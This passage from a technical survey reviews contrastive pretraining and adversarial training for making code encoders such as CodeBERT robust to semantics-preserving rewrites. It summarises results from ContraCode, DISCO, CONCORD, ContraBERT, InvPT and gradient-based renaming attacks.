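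The adversarial version generated 4 or 16 variants of one program in each pair and kept the variant that misled the model most. The main comparison was with masked-token pretraining, which hides some of a program's tokens and trains the model to restore them. The table gives AUROC (%).

| Model | Natural code | Worst of 4 variants | Worst of 16 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, no network | 69.6 | 31.6 | 12.1 |
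| Untrained network | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Masked-token pretraining | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| ContraCode | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both objectives together | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

Scores can fall far below 50% because the search makes matching programs look different and unrelated programs look alike. Compared with masked-token pretraining, ContraCode recovered 81% of the loss with 4 variants and 77% with 16. Its advantage on natural code was 1.7 points, with a standard error of nearly 0.8 points on each score. That is a small gain, especially as a network with random weights already reached 72.3%.

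The hybrid, which trains on both objectives, was the best model on natural code but lost nearly all its advantage under attack. A plausible explanation is that it relies on variable names. To predict a masked variable name such as `total`, a model has to keep track of names, which are evidence of what a program does. For example, two people who write a program to add numbers may well both call a variable `sum`. An encoder that keeps this information will do better on ordinary code and worse once an attacker has replaced the names. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that masked-token training may teach useful but fragile features.

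Part of the hybrid's weakness may come from how its token vectors were combined into program vectors. They were averaged for the hybrid, while the other models used the maximum, because those methods worked best for each. The comparison between ContraCode and the hybrid therefore changes both the pretraining and the method of combining vectors. In any case, it doesn't show that making a model more robust must make it less accurate, since ContraCode beat masked-token pretraining on both natural and transformed code.

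The adversarial variants all used transformations from ContraCode's training, so the test does not measure robustness to unseen transformation types. The natural pairs do differ in ways that none of ContraCode's transformations produce, such as using another algorithm, but the gain on those pairs was small. A more recent test has the same limitation. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) reports that renaming and reordering attacks succeeded less often against the contrastive encoder ContraBERT than against other models, but ContraBERT had been trained on both kinds of rewrite.

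### Type inference and function naming

Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders on two tasks with ordinary code. In type inference, a model predicts the types of variables and functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations. In function naming, it predicts a function's name from its body. The table gives accuracy (%) for type inference and F1 (%) for function naming. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a program token by token.

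| Task and network | No pretraining | No pretraining, augmented data | Masked-token pretraining | ContraCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types, Transformer | 45.66 | 44.14 | 40.85 | 46.86 |
| Types, LSTM | 51.73 | 50.33 | 50.24 | 54.01 |
| Names, Transformer | 16.86 | 15.65 | 12.45 | 17.24 |

ContraCode improved on no pretraining by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Masked-token pretraining on the same transformed functions made the models worse, so the difference between the two methods must come from the training objective.

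The second column of results offers only limited evidence that variants help in pretraining but do harm in supervised training. Type labels belong to individual tokens, and most rewrites would have separated the labels from their tokens, so for type inference Jain and colleagues used only line deletion and varied token splitting. Line deletion can break the program, and token splitting doesn't rewrite it at all. Only the naming experiment included renaming and dead-code insertion, and it also used line deletion.

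Jain and colleagues suggest that augmentation hurts because the training programs no longer resemble the test programs, which is the bias that Chen and colleagues' theory predicts. For function naming, ContraCode's fine-tuning used the same four transformations that had lowered the score of the model without pretraining, so returning to ordinary code for fine-tuning can't fully explain how ContraCode avoids this bias.

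They also left out groups of transformations during a shorter pretraining run of the LSTM. With the full set, type-inference accuracy was 52.7%. It fell to 51.9% without renaming, 51.1% without line deletion and 50.7% without the group that includes dead-code removal and constant folding. Line deletion, the only transformation they class as lossy, contributed more than renaming. Some of the benefit is probably regularisation, as with the broken programs in supervised augmentation.

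These experiments don't show whether a ContraCode model is still robust after fine-tuning. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an attack that changes one place in a program, for example by renaming a variable or inserting a print statement. For summarising Python functions, ContraCode pretraining raised the score from 33.3 to 36.3 on original code and from 26.2 to 29.0 on attacked code, so the gap between original and attacked code stayed at about 7 points. The gap also barely changed for Java summaries and code completion, but in clone detection it shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4.

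Jia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. This is probably part of the reason, but the gap was 10 points even when they froze the encoder and trained only the network that writes the summaries. An encoder trained on random variants can evidently still be sensitive to a single well-chosen edit.

### Corder, a parallel method for Java

Bui, Yu and Jiang (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Code Retrieval and Summarization via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, developed a similar method called Corder. It applies two randomly chosen transformations to each Java function and uses the rest of the batch as negatives, without a queue. The five transformations are renaming variables, inserting unused statements, swapping independent statements, exchanging for-loops and while-loops, and replacing switch statements with if-statements.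 When searching for programs that solve the same problem, a Transformer scored 0.84 with Corder and 0.69 with masked-token pretraining, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain is in standard accuracy, since Bui and colleagues did not test on transformed programs.

Corder's most useful result is its comparison of individual transformations. Renaming applied to 919,823 functions, but a Transformer pretrained on renaming alone scored only 0.411 at finding code from an English description. Swapping statements applied to just 64,953 functions, but pretraining on it alone gave 0.639. The same network scored 0.651 with no pretraining and 0.728 with all five transformations together. Every transformation used alone gave a lower score than no pretraining, and only the combination helped. Bui and colleagues conclude that changes to a program's structure matter more than changes to its names, which fits Jain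 and colleagues' finding that renaming contributed least.

### Whether the variants look too alike

Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Soft-Labeled Contrastive Pre-training for Function-level Code Representation*, object that transformed programs keep the structure of the original. For example, a sorting function with a condition inside two nested loops still has that structure after renaming. A model can match the two versions by recognising this structure, without learning anything about sorting.

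Two variants of the same program can have very different text and almost the same structure, because renaming changes many tokens while leaving every loop in place. Jain and colleagues measured the difference in text by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one program into another, then dividing by the length of the longer program. The result averaged 65% for positive pairs and 86% for unrelated functions, but it doesn't measure how much their structure differs.

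Li and colleagues' method, SCodeR, pairs a function with the comment its programmer wrote, or cuts out a complete piece of syntax and pairs it with the remaining code. For `sum`, it might pair the for-loop with the rest of the function. Because these two pieces aren't equivalent, the encoder learns which pieces of code and text belong together, rather than learning that equivalent programs should have the same vector.

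Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on code search in six programming languages, starting from the encoder UniXcoder, which scored 74.4 out of 100. Further pretraining with transformed programs raised the score to 74.6, while pairs made from pieces of syntax raised it to 75.4. Adding comments brought it to 75.9. However, the transformed programs involved only renaming and dead-code insertion, which leave most of a program's structure unchanged, so this was a weak test of transformations. It also measured only how well the model matched code with English descriptions, where one would expect comments to help, and did not measure robustness.

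SCodeR also deals with negatives that are really equivalent programs. A second network takes two texts together as input and estimates how related they are, and the encoder learns from these estimates instead of treating every negative as equally wrong. In one example, the comment is "Compute Mean Value", the matching function divides `sum(x)` by `len(x)`, and another function computes the same mean with a loop. The second network gave these two functions weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and an unrelated sorting function almost none. Training with these weights added another 0.9 points in code search.

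### Negatives with an injected bug

Negatives can also be too easy. When Zubkov and colleagues first trained encoders to match contest programs with their transformed copies, the encoders did well on the training data but much worse on new programs. Each batch contained solutions to different problems, so an encoder could often find the right copy just by recognising the problem. The researchers then filled each batch with solutions to a single problem, so that recognising the problem no longer identified the copy.

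A harder negative still is a near-copy that behaves differently. In ContraCode, a negative is nearly always some other function, so an encoder can succeed by ignoring small edits altogether. That would be a serious fault in a bug detector, because many bugs consist of a small edit. Changing one character in the loop of `sum` makes it read past the end of the array:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
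    total += a[i];
}
```

*Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (Ding, Buratti and colleagues, 2021) presents DISCO, a training method that creates an equivalent variant of each function and a copy with an injected bug. To inject the bug, DISCO can change a data type, a pointer, a condition, a variable, a value or the arguments of a function call. The buggy copies serve as additional negatives in the InfoNCE loss.

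Suppose an encoder relies on the exact text and gives `sum` a similarity of 0.6 to its renamed variant, 0.1 to an unrelated function and 0.95 to the buggy copy. At DISCO's temperature of 0.05, the loss is only about 0.00005 if the unrelated function is the only negative, so the encoder gets almost no training signal. Adding the buggy copy as a second negative raises the loss to about 7.

The table shows DISCO's results as it adds each kind of pair. REVEAL and CodeXGLUE test vulnerability detection and are scored by F1 (%) and accuracy (%), respectively. POJ-104 tests searching for programs that solve the same problem and is scored out of 100.

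| Pretraining | REVEAL | CodeXGLUE | POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens only | 36.9 | 61.8 | 83.3 |
| Adding equivalent variants | 42.6 | 64.4 | 82.4 |
| Adding buggy copies as well | 44.2 | 63.6 | 82.7 |

Buggy copies helped on REVEAL but not on CodeXGLUE. Ding and colleagues explain that REVEAL contains thousands of functions in versions from before and after a bug fix, which often differ by only a few tokens, while CodeXGLUE has no such pairs. They also found that masked-token pretraining alone did best on POJ-104. They suspect that their transformations don't resemble the ways people write different solutions to the same problem, which supports Li and colleagues' objection.

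An injected "bug" may also be harmless. DISCO replaces comparison operators at random, so it could change `i < n` in `sum` to `i != n`. The function would still give the same result for every array, because `i` starts at 0 and reaches `n` exactly. Training would then push the representations of two equivalent programs apart.

Ding, Pujar and colleagues (2023), in *CONCORD*, extended the approach with a wider range of transformations, including rewritten loops and swapped if-else branches. They also tested whether existing encoders place a function closer to an equivalent variant or to a buggy copy. For each of 10,000 unfamiliar functions, they made one variant and one buggy copy, then searched all 20,000 generated programs for the one closest to the original. With CodeBERT, the closest program was the buggy copy 86% of the time and the variant 12%. After further training with CONCORD, it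 was the variant 97% of the time and the buggy copy 1%. The same tool had generated the training pairs, so this test again measures robustness to known types of rewrite.

CONCORD also improved standard accuracy, raising CodeBERT's score from 82.7 to 89.3 on POJ-104 and from 67.6 to 69.7 in Java code search. Part of the gain may come from an added objective in which the model predicts each token's place in the program's syntax. The extra training took only 3,000 steps, and Ding and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics cards.

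It is less clear how much of this depends on equivalent programs. Ding and colleagues trained another version that encodes the same program twice while randomly switching off parts of the network. The two slightly different vectors form the positive pair, and the negatives are other programs in the batch. This version used neither transformed programs nor injected bugs, yet it matched CONCORD's score of 86.5 on a Java clone-detection test and came within a point of its accuracy on two bug-detection sets. CONCORD was clearly better on POJ-104, scoring 91.5 against 88.5. Much of the benefit for standard accuracy therefore seems to come from contrastive training in general. Ding and colleagues did not report how the version without transformations handles rewritten code.

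Ding and colleagues did report one result that bears on unseen transformation types. DISCO creates its variants by renaming variables and functions and reordering statements, so it never rewrites loops or swaps branches. In a search for equivalent variants among CONCORD's pairs, a model trained on DISCO's pairs found the right one 64% of the time, compared with 96% for a model trained on CONCORD's pairs. They attribute the difference to DISCO's artificial names, such as `VAR_0`, but the missing types of rewrite could explain it just as well.

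## InvPT: multi-positive contrastive training of existing encoders

InvPT (short for invariant pretraining), which He and colleagues published in August 2026, uses contrastive training to continue the pretraining of encoders that other researchers have released. The study is the most recent to measure how much robustness encoders gain from such training, and it tests them after fine-tuning. Two of the four encoders had already gone through ContraBERT, an earlier method of the same kind.

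### ContraBERT: comments and code together

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) began *ContraBERT* by testing CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on POJ-104. They took the programs that each encoder handled correctly and renamed up to eight variables in each. With eight variables renamed, accuracy fell to about 40%.

They then continued pretraining both encoders on commented functions in six programming languages. Each input is a comment followed by its function, and its positive is the same pair with one edit to the comment and one to the code. There are five possible code edits: renaming the function, renaming variables, inserting dead code, swapping independent statements and deleting a line. There are four possible comment edits: translating the comment into German and back, deleting single words, copying them and swapping them. The training loss combines masked-token prediction with InfoNCE, using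 a second encoder and a queue of negatives as in ContraCode.

The resulting encoders are ContraBERT_C, built from CodeBERT, and ContraBERT_G, built from GraphCodeBERT. Both still handled about 65% of their programs correctly after eight renamings. Liu and colleagues also repeated the training with one edit left out at a time. Without variable renaming, the figure dropped to 29% for ContraBERT_C and 31% for ContraBERT_G. When any other edit was left out, it stayed between 61% and 65%. So nearly all the protection against renamed variables came from training on renamed variables. Training still included renamed functions, but that did not make up for the loss.

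ContraBERT also improved standard accuracy. It raised CodeBERT's score on POJ-104 from 84.3 to 90.5 out of 100, whereas masked-token training alone on the same extra data raised it to only 86.3. Gains on vulnerability detection and code search were smaller. Training with the contrastive loss but without the masked-token loss lowered the POJ-104 score to 81.4 and the share of exactly correct translations from Java to C# from 59.0% to 34.6%. Liu and colleagues explain that translation depends on good representations of individual tokens, which the contrastive loss does nothing to preserve.

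*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* later tested a wider range of rewrites and found a modest benefit from ContraBERT's training. It used GPT-4 to apply 28 kinds of rewrite, including loop conversions and changes to function parameters, neither of which ContraBERT's training had covered. On programs that every model had attributed correctly, the attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time against CodeBERT and 11.0% against ContraBERT_C. The rates were 11.8% for GraphCodeBERT and 11.2% for ContraBERT_G.

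### Six rewrites, no comments

InvPT trains on code without comments, so it can use undocumented functions. It applies six rewrites. In the table, `p` is a condition and `B` is a block of code.

| Rewrite | Before | After | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | `total` | `qzv` | Java, C/C++, Python |
| While-loop to for-loop | `while (p) {B}` | `for (; p; ) {B}` | Java, C/C++ |
| For-loop to while-loop | `for (init; p; inc) {B}` | `init; while (p) {B; inc}` | Java, C/C++ |
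| Expand increment | `x++` | `x += 1` | Java, C/C++ |
| Expand addition | `x += 1` | `x = x + 1` | Java, C/C++, Python |
| Reverse condition | `if (p) {B1} else {B2}` | `if (!p) {B2} else {B1}` | Java, C/C++, Python |

If an if-statement has no else, the last rewrite leaves the first branch empty and moves the code into a new else. Python code gets only three of the six rewrites, which affects how to interpret the results.

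Each training variant comes from a single rewrite of the original function. He and colleagues also pair some functions with themselves. Masked-token training hides a random 15% of the tokens, so the two copies usually have different tokens hidden. Such a pair is easy to match, while a function and its fully renamed variant may share few tokens. Any batch can contain both kinds of pair.

### Two variants of one function in a batch

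Because InvPT applies several rewrites to each function, two pairs made from the same function can end up in one batch. He and colleagues illustrate the problem with a batch of four pairs from three functions, A, B and C, where A appears twice with different rewrites. Positions 0 to 3 hold the originals and positions 4 to 7 hold their variants.

| Position | Program | Positive under InfoNCE | Positives in InvPT |
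|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, original | 4 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 1 | B, original | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | C, original | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | A, original | 7 | 0, 4, 7 |
| 4 | A, first variant | 0 | 0, 3, 7 |
| 5 | B, variant | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | C, variant | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | A, second variant | 3 | 0, 3, 4 |

Under ordinary InfoNCE, each program has one positive, the other half of its pair, and the remaining six programs are its negatives. Training would therefore push the program at position 0 away from the second variant of A, and even from position 3, which holds the same function as position 0. Of the 48 negatives in this batch, 8 are equivalent to the program they are contrasted with.

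InvPT avoids this by using SHA-256, a standard method for turning text into a short fingerprint, to compute each program's identifier from the text of its original function. All versions of A have the same identifier, so the training software can mark them as positives for one another.

The loss that accepts several positives comes from image recognition, where Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used it to group pictures with the same label. For program $x_i$ with a set of positives $P(i)$, it averages the InfoNCE loss over the positives:

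$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(s(x_i,x_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(s(x_i,x_j)/\tau)}$$

InvPT sets the temperature $\tau$ to 0.1. It adds this loss, with equal weight, to the masked-token loss averaged over the original and its variant.

In the earlier example, two variants each have a similarity of 0.9 to `sum`, and two unrelated functions have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. Each variant's share of the total is then about 0.495. The training signal for each program is proportional to the difference between its share and a target share. InfoNCE sets a target of 1 for the chosen positive and 0 for everything else, so it pushes the second variant away with a strength of 0.495. The multi-positive loss sets a target of one half for each variant, which leaves a difference of only 0.005. Both losses equal 0.70, but the lowest possible value with two positives is 0.69,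 so training can barely reduce the multi-positive loss any further.

The position of the average in the formula also matters. Khosla and colleagues compared this loss with an alternative that averages the shares before taking the logarithm. Suppose one variant of `sum` has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The formula above pulls the distant variant closer with a strength of 0.45. The alternative pulls it with a strength below 0.001, because one close positive is enough to make that loss small. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the formula above reached 78.7% accuracy and the alternative 67.4%.

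### Gains on transformed programs

He and colleagues applied InvPT to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and the two ContraBERT encoders, using Java and Python functions. Each run took about 20 hours on four H100 GPUs. They then fine-tuned both the original and the InvPT-trained encoders for two tasks on four collections of contest solutions: Java250, Python800, C++1400 and POJ-104, which contains C and C++. In clone detection, the model searches for other solutions to the same problem as a given program, and a score of 100 means that it ranks all of them above every other program. In classification, it predicts which problem a program solves.

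The transformed test programs had undergone all the applicable rewrites one after another. The table gives CodeBERT's scores without and with InvPT.

| Test | Standard accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, Java250 | 77.28 → 82.44 | 51.16 → 59.27 | 0.31 |
| Clones, Python800 | 83.71 → 85.63 | 62.17 → 70.55 | 0.39 |
| Clones, C++1400 | 56.21 → 57.80 | 25.59 → 31.43 | 0.19 |
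| Clones, POJ-104 | 85.47 → 88.81 | 55.96 → 62.03 | 0.21 |
| Classification, Java250 | 97.80 → 98.16 | 65.81 → 70.10 | 0.13 |
| Classification, Python800 | 98.92 → 99.00 | 63.26 → 82.42 | 0.54 |
| Classification, C++1400 | 89.63 → 89.94 | 39.92 → 43.69 | 0.08 |
| Classification, POJ-104 | 98.51 → 98.63 | 50.97 → 53.67 | 0.06 |

InvPT raised accuracy on transformed programs in all 32 comparisons across the four encoders, by a median of 8.07 points for clone detection and 3.56 for classification. Most of the lost accuracy was still not recovered, as the median recovery was 29.6% for clone detection and 8.7% for classification. A classifier can score high on the standard test and still fail on many transformed programs. CodeBERT named the right problem for 98.5% of the original POJ-104 programs but only about half of the transformed ones, and InvPT barely raised its accuracy on the transformed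 programs.

On Java250, the rewrites lowered CodeBERT's clone-detection accuracy by 26.12 points, and InvPT recovered 8.11 of those points (31%). InvPT also raised CodeBERT's accuracy on the original programs by 5.16 points, so the gap between original and transformed programs shrank by only about 3 points. Averaged over all 16 clone-detection comparisons, the gap fell from 26.8 points to 21.5. InvPT thus reduced sensitivity modestly, whereas GenCode's augmentation had raised both scores and left the gap unchanged.

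Accuracy on ordinary code also rose in 30 of the 32 comparisons, mostly by small amounts, and fell by 0.30 and 0.14 points in the other two. Both tasks depend only on what a program does, but some other tasks depend on its style. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, compared 14 encoders and found that those best at retrieving programs that do the same thing were generally the worst at retrieving programs by the same author.

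The largest gain in classification was 19.16 points, for CodeBERT on Python800. The next largest was 10.67 points, and He and colleagues treat the 19.16 as an outlier. Python also had the highest recovery fractions in clone detection, between 39% and 49%. One likely reason is that a Python test program combines at most three rewrites, so it stays closer to the training programs, which have one rewrite each.

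ContraBERT's earlier advantage mostly disappeared on the combined rewrites in Java. In clone detection on transformed Java250, ContraBERT_C scored 49.64, below the 51.16 of the CodeBERT model it came from, and ContraBERT_G was only 0.27 points above GraphCodeBERT. Of InvPT's six rewrites, ContraBERT had trained only on variable renaming. The result depends on the dataset, since both ContraBERT encoders kept a clear lead over the originals on POJ-104. CodeSage was also vulnerable despite its larger size of 1.3 billion parameters, falling from 72.43 to 25.92 on Java250.

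### Transfer to C and C++

InvPT's training data contained no C or C++, yet the encoders became more robust in both languages. On transformed C++1400, clone detection improved by 3.42 to 5.84 points and classification by 1.05 to 3.77. Standard clone-detection accuracy on C++1400 rose by at most 1.59 points, so a general improvement in handling C++ can't explain most of the clone-detection gain. The POJ-104 results are less clear, because GraphCodeBERT gained 8.69 points on transformed programs but also 6.57 on the originals.

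The transfer was only partial, with InvPT recovering 28% to 34% of the loss in clone detection on Java250 and 12% to 19% on C++1400. He and colleagues attribute the transfer to the rewrites changing structures that all these languages have, and to the many keywords and symbols the languages share. Java and C++ are especially close, and the loop in `sum` would look the same in both. The result is therefore little evidence of how well InvPT would transfer to languages with a very different syntax, such as Haskell.

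He and colleagues write that the original encoders were pretrained on C and C++, but Liu and colleagues list the six languages in the pretraining dataset as Java, Python, Ruby, Go, PHP and JavaScript. If that list is right, the encoders were first trained on C++ during fine-tuning, using untransformed programs.

Robustness in a new language is different from placing a Java program near its C++ equivalent, which He and colleagues don't claim to do. Encoders of this size can be very poor at matching programs across languages. In Sun and colleagues' tests, UniXcoder, which also has 125 million parameters, returned a solution to the same problem in another language in its top ten results for only 13% of queries. CodeR, a 2025 encoder with 1.5 billion parameters, did so for more than 99%.

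### How much the contrastive loss contributes

He and colleagues trained three further versions of CodeBERT to find out where the gains come from. Removing the contrastive loss and keeping only masked-token training on original and transformed code lowered clone detection scores on transformed programs by 2.28 to 4.52 points. On the original POJ-104 programs, this version scored 83.87, below the 85.47 of CodeBERT without extra training. They conclude that the contrastive loss is the main source of improvement.

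Their figures support this for POJ-104 but less well elsewhere. On transformed Java250, masked-token training alone raised the score from 51.16 to 56.12, 61% of InvPT's total gain. It accounted for 73% of the gain on Python800, 49% on C++1400 and 26% on POJ-104. Some of this may be the effect of longer training, since the comparison did not include a version of CodeBERT with continued pretraining on untransformed code alone.

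The other two changes mattered less. Removing the pairs of identical programs lowered transformed accuracy by 0.28 to 1.35 points on three datasets and raised it by 0.39 on POJ-104. Adding comments raised transformed accuracy by 2.08 points on two datasets and slightly lowered it on the other two. These mixed results are weak evidence against comments, but they suggest that training for invariance can work without them.

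None of the three versions replaces the multi-positive loss with ordinary InfoNCE, so the experiments don't measure how much that loss contributes. The false negatives in the four-pair example are still a good reason to expect it to do better than InfoNCE.

### Familiar rewrites and older encoders

InvPT's tests include only transformation types seen in training. They leave out inserting dead code and restructuring functions, which seem to be among the hardest types. Sun and colleagues found that these two moved the encoders' vectors the most, while rewriting loops and conditions moved them the least.

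A model can be less robust to a type of rewrite it was trained on when different software applies it. In *Auto-SPT*, Google researchers fine-tuned a CodeBERT clone detector on four common rewrites, including renaming and loop conversion. Its robustness improved most against the software that had produced the training variants, and only slightly against versions of the same four rewrites that a language model had programmed to be harder to recognise. Training on the harder versions improved robustness to both. He et al. used the same operators for training and testing, so their gains could be partly specific to one implementation.

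They also ran each experiment only once, and they warn against relying on differences of a point or less. That affects several of the comparisons between versions of CodeBERT, but not the main clone-detection gains. They didn't compare InvPT with adding the same variants to the fine-tuning data, which takes less compute, so it is unknown which gives more robustness. InvPT's extra training is easier to justify if one encoder serves many tasks. Because its goal is invariance, the method doesn't directly apply to models that write code, which need equivariance.

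Encoders of CodeBERT's generation are no longer the best choice for many searches. In *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026) tested how well 17 models, without fine-tuning, found Java solutions to the same problem. On average, 9% of CodeBERT's first 50 results were correct, compared with 97% for a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3 Embedding. The Qwen model processed code about 70% as fast as CodeBERT.

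The newer encoders are still sensitive to rewriting. Venuta and colleagues conclude that the strongest ones are robust to changes in style, comments and names, but CodeXEmbed, one of them, fell from 87% to 72% on Java after a language model rewrote the programs and the researchers removed the comments. On *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for code search in C and C++, the scores of leading models, including Voyage-code-3, dropped sharply when meaningless names replaced the original identifiers. Among the open models, OASIS, whose training data included examples designed to improve robustness, lost the least.

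## Adversarial training against sequences of transformations

InvPT makes each training variant with a single rewrite, without checking whether the model already handles it. Adversarial training instead searches for variants that the current model handles badly and trains on those. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (released 2020, published 2022) let the search apply several rewrites in a row. Two other early studies allowed different rewrites and tested other defences alongside adversarial training. All three used small networks that are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but experiments from 2026 on somewhat newer models showed the same difficulties.

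### An adversary with several moves

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an adversary that may apply $k$ transformations one after another. They used eight types. Three rename local variables, parameters or fields, and two insert dead code or print statements. The others replace true and false with equivalent expressions, unroll while-loops and wrap code in a try-catch block. (Inserting print statements isn't strictly behaviour-preserving.)

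Most of these transformations have parameters, such as the new name or the place to insert a statement. Write $t_i$ for the $i$-th transformation in the sequence and $p_i$ for its parameters. The adversary turns a program $x$ into

$$q(x) = t_k(\ldots t_2(t_1(x; p_1); p_2) \ldots; p_k)$$

Training uses the min-max objective from the introduction, with the set $Q^k$ of all such sequences as the permitted transformations, so each program contributes the loss $\max_{q \in Q^k} L(\theta, q(x), y)$.

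Nobody can compute this maximum exactly. With eight types of transformation and $k = 5$, there are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of transformation types. If each step also allows 10 places and 10,000 names, each sequence has $10^{25}$ possible settings. The search would also have to start again after every training step, because the hardest variant can change whenever the model's parameters do.

A model that is robust to every sequence of up to five transformations is also robust to single transformations, but the converse doesn't necessarily hold. If a function contains two informative names, a model may still predict correctly when either one is removed by relying on the other, and fail only when both are removed. Training at $k = 1$ never includes examples with both names removed.

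### Sketches with holes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search in two. They first choose transformations and places at random, which produces a sketch, meaning a transformed program with holes where the new names belong. This is a sketch of `sum` after one renaming and one dead-code insertion:

```c
int sum(int a[], int n) {
    int HOLE_1 = 0;
    if (0) { int HOLE_2 = 0; }
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
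        HOLE_1 += a[i];
    }
    return HOLE_1;
}
```

The second part of the search uses the model's gradient to fill the holes with names that raise the loss. The completed program is used in place of the one that would maximize the loss.

Gradients can be used to choose names because each name enters the network as a vector, and one can calculate how a small change in that vector would affect the loss. Structural rewrites such as loop unrolling can't be applied by small amounts, so they have to be chosen another way, in this case at random.

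Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, had already used gradients in this way to rename variables. Their method, DAMP, represents a name as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the name in use and 0 everywhere else. Ordinary training holds the program fixed and calculates how the loss depends on the model's parameters. DAMP holds the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss depends on each entry of the one-hot vector. If $g_v$ is the gradient for name $v$, then replacing name $u$ with $v$ changes the loss by approximately

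$$L(v) - L(u) \approx g_v - g_u$$

One pass through the network gives the gradients for the whole vocabulary. If they are −0.5 for the current name `total`, 0.6 for `zed` and 0.8 for `sort`, then replacing `total` with `zed` should increase the loss by about 1.1 and replacing it with `sort` by about 1.3, so the search tries `sort`.

The prediction relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing one name with another. DAMP therefore runs the model on the renamed program to check whether the output has changed. If it hasn't, the search can take another step from the new name or try the next-best candidates.

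### Random variants and chosen ones

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models to predict the names of Java and Python functions from their bodies. They compared a simple network that reads the program token by token with code2seq, which also reads paths through the program's syntax tree. Adversarial training beat random data augmentation in all their comparisons.

A later experiment on the token-reading network suggests why. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) took Python functions that the network had named correctly and changed up to five places in each. When they chose both the places and the new tokens at random, the network's answers didn't change, so training on such variants would have little to correct. They also tested Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack, which chooses the places at random but uses gradients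 to choose the tokens. The network then got 19.9% of the words in the names wrong after one change and 37.5% after five, and its F1 fell from 100 to 78.2 and 59.5 respectively. F1 started at 100 because the test included only correctly named functions. On the full dataset, it was 34.3.

Random renaming isn't always so harmless. Yefet and colleagues tested it against another network, code2vec, with as many attempts as DAMP, and it changed the predicted name for about two thirds of the functions, compared with 94% for DAMP.

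Code2seq was harder to make robust than the simpler network and had weaknesses that the simpler one lacked, even though it uses the syntax tree, and renaming doesn't change the tree's shape. Adversarially trained models also had better standard accuracy on code from sources they hadn't trained on, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found no clear advantage when they moved the models to another programming language.

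### Which defences cost accuracy

Yefet and colleagues' attacks make a single change to a program. In one example, code2vec correctly predicts the name `sort` for a Java function with 98.5% confidence. Renaming the function's variable `array` to `ttypes` changes the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` instead changes it to `escape`.

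They compared several defences against such attacks. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of functions for which the model kept its correct answer when any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

| Defence | F1 on original code | Renaming | Dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | 22.8 |
| Hide all variable names at test time | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hide them in training as well | 90.4 | 100 | 100 |
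| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4 | 96.7 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8 | 99.3 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6 | 31.1 |

Hiding variable names makes the model invariant to both attacks by construction, but it lowers F1 by nearly 10 points even after retraining, because the names contain information about what a function does.

Outlier detection finds the variable whose vector lies furthest from the average of the other names and literals in the function, and hides it if the distance exceeds a threshold. It needs no retraining and has the best balance in the table, but Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could restrict the search to names whose distance falls below the threshold.

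Adversarial training added the loss on a freshly renamed variant to the loss on the original at every step. Fine-tuning followed ordinary training and made one pass over renamed variants alone. It lost 15 points of F1 and gained very little protection, which was worse than adversarial training on both measures. Keeping the originals in the training data and continuing the search beyond one pass both seem to matter.

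Adversarial training probably lowers F1 by slightly less than the measured five points. Yefet and colleagues tested only on functions that the undefended model had named correctly, which leaves out any functions that only the retrained model names correctly. Two undefended models that they retrained with smaller vocabularies scored 98 and 99 on the same test, which suggests that this selection accounts for one or two of the five points.

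The dead-code column shows a rare sign of protection against an unseen transformation type. The training variants had renamed variables, yet resistance to inserted declarations rose from 22.8% to 99.3%. However, the two attacks are similar, because an unused declaration affects the model mainly through the name it introduces, and DAMP finds that name with the same gradient search. The result is not evidence of protection against rewritten loops.

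### Why adversarial training alone fell short

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, gained much less from adversarial training. Their models predicted the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. The permitted changes included renaming and adding dead code or extra function arguments. They also included edits such as replacing 2 with 7, which change what a program does but not its types.

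A prediction counted as robust only if the network was correct on all of up to 1,300 modified versions of the program, so the accuracy is worst-case. The table shows the effect of adversarial training on five networks. The recovery fraction is calculated from the paper's figures. GCN, GNT and GGNN take the program as a graph.

| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) | Recovery fraction |
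|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 → 87.5 | 44.9 → 51.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 → 87.1 | 52.4 → 55.1 | 0.08 |
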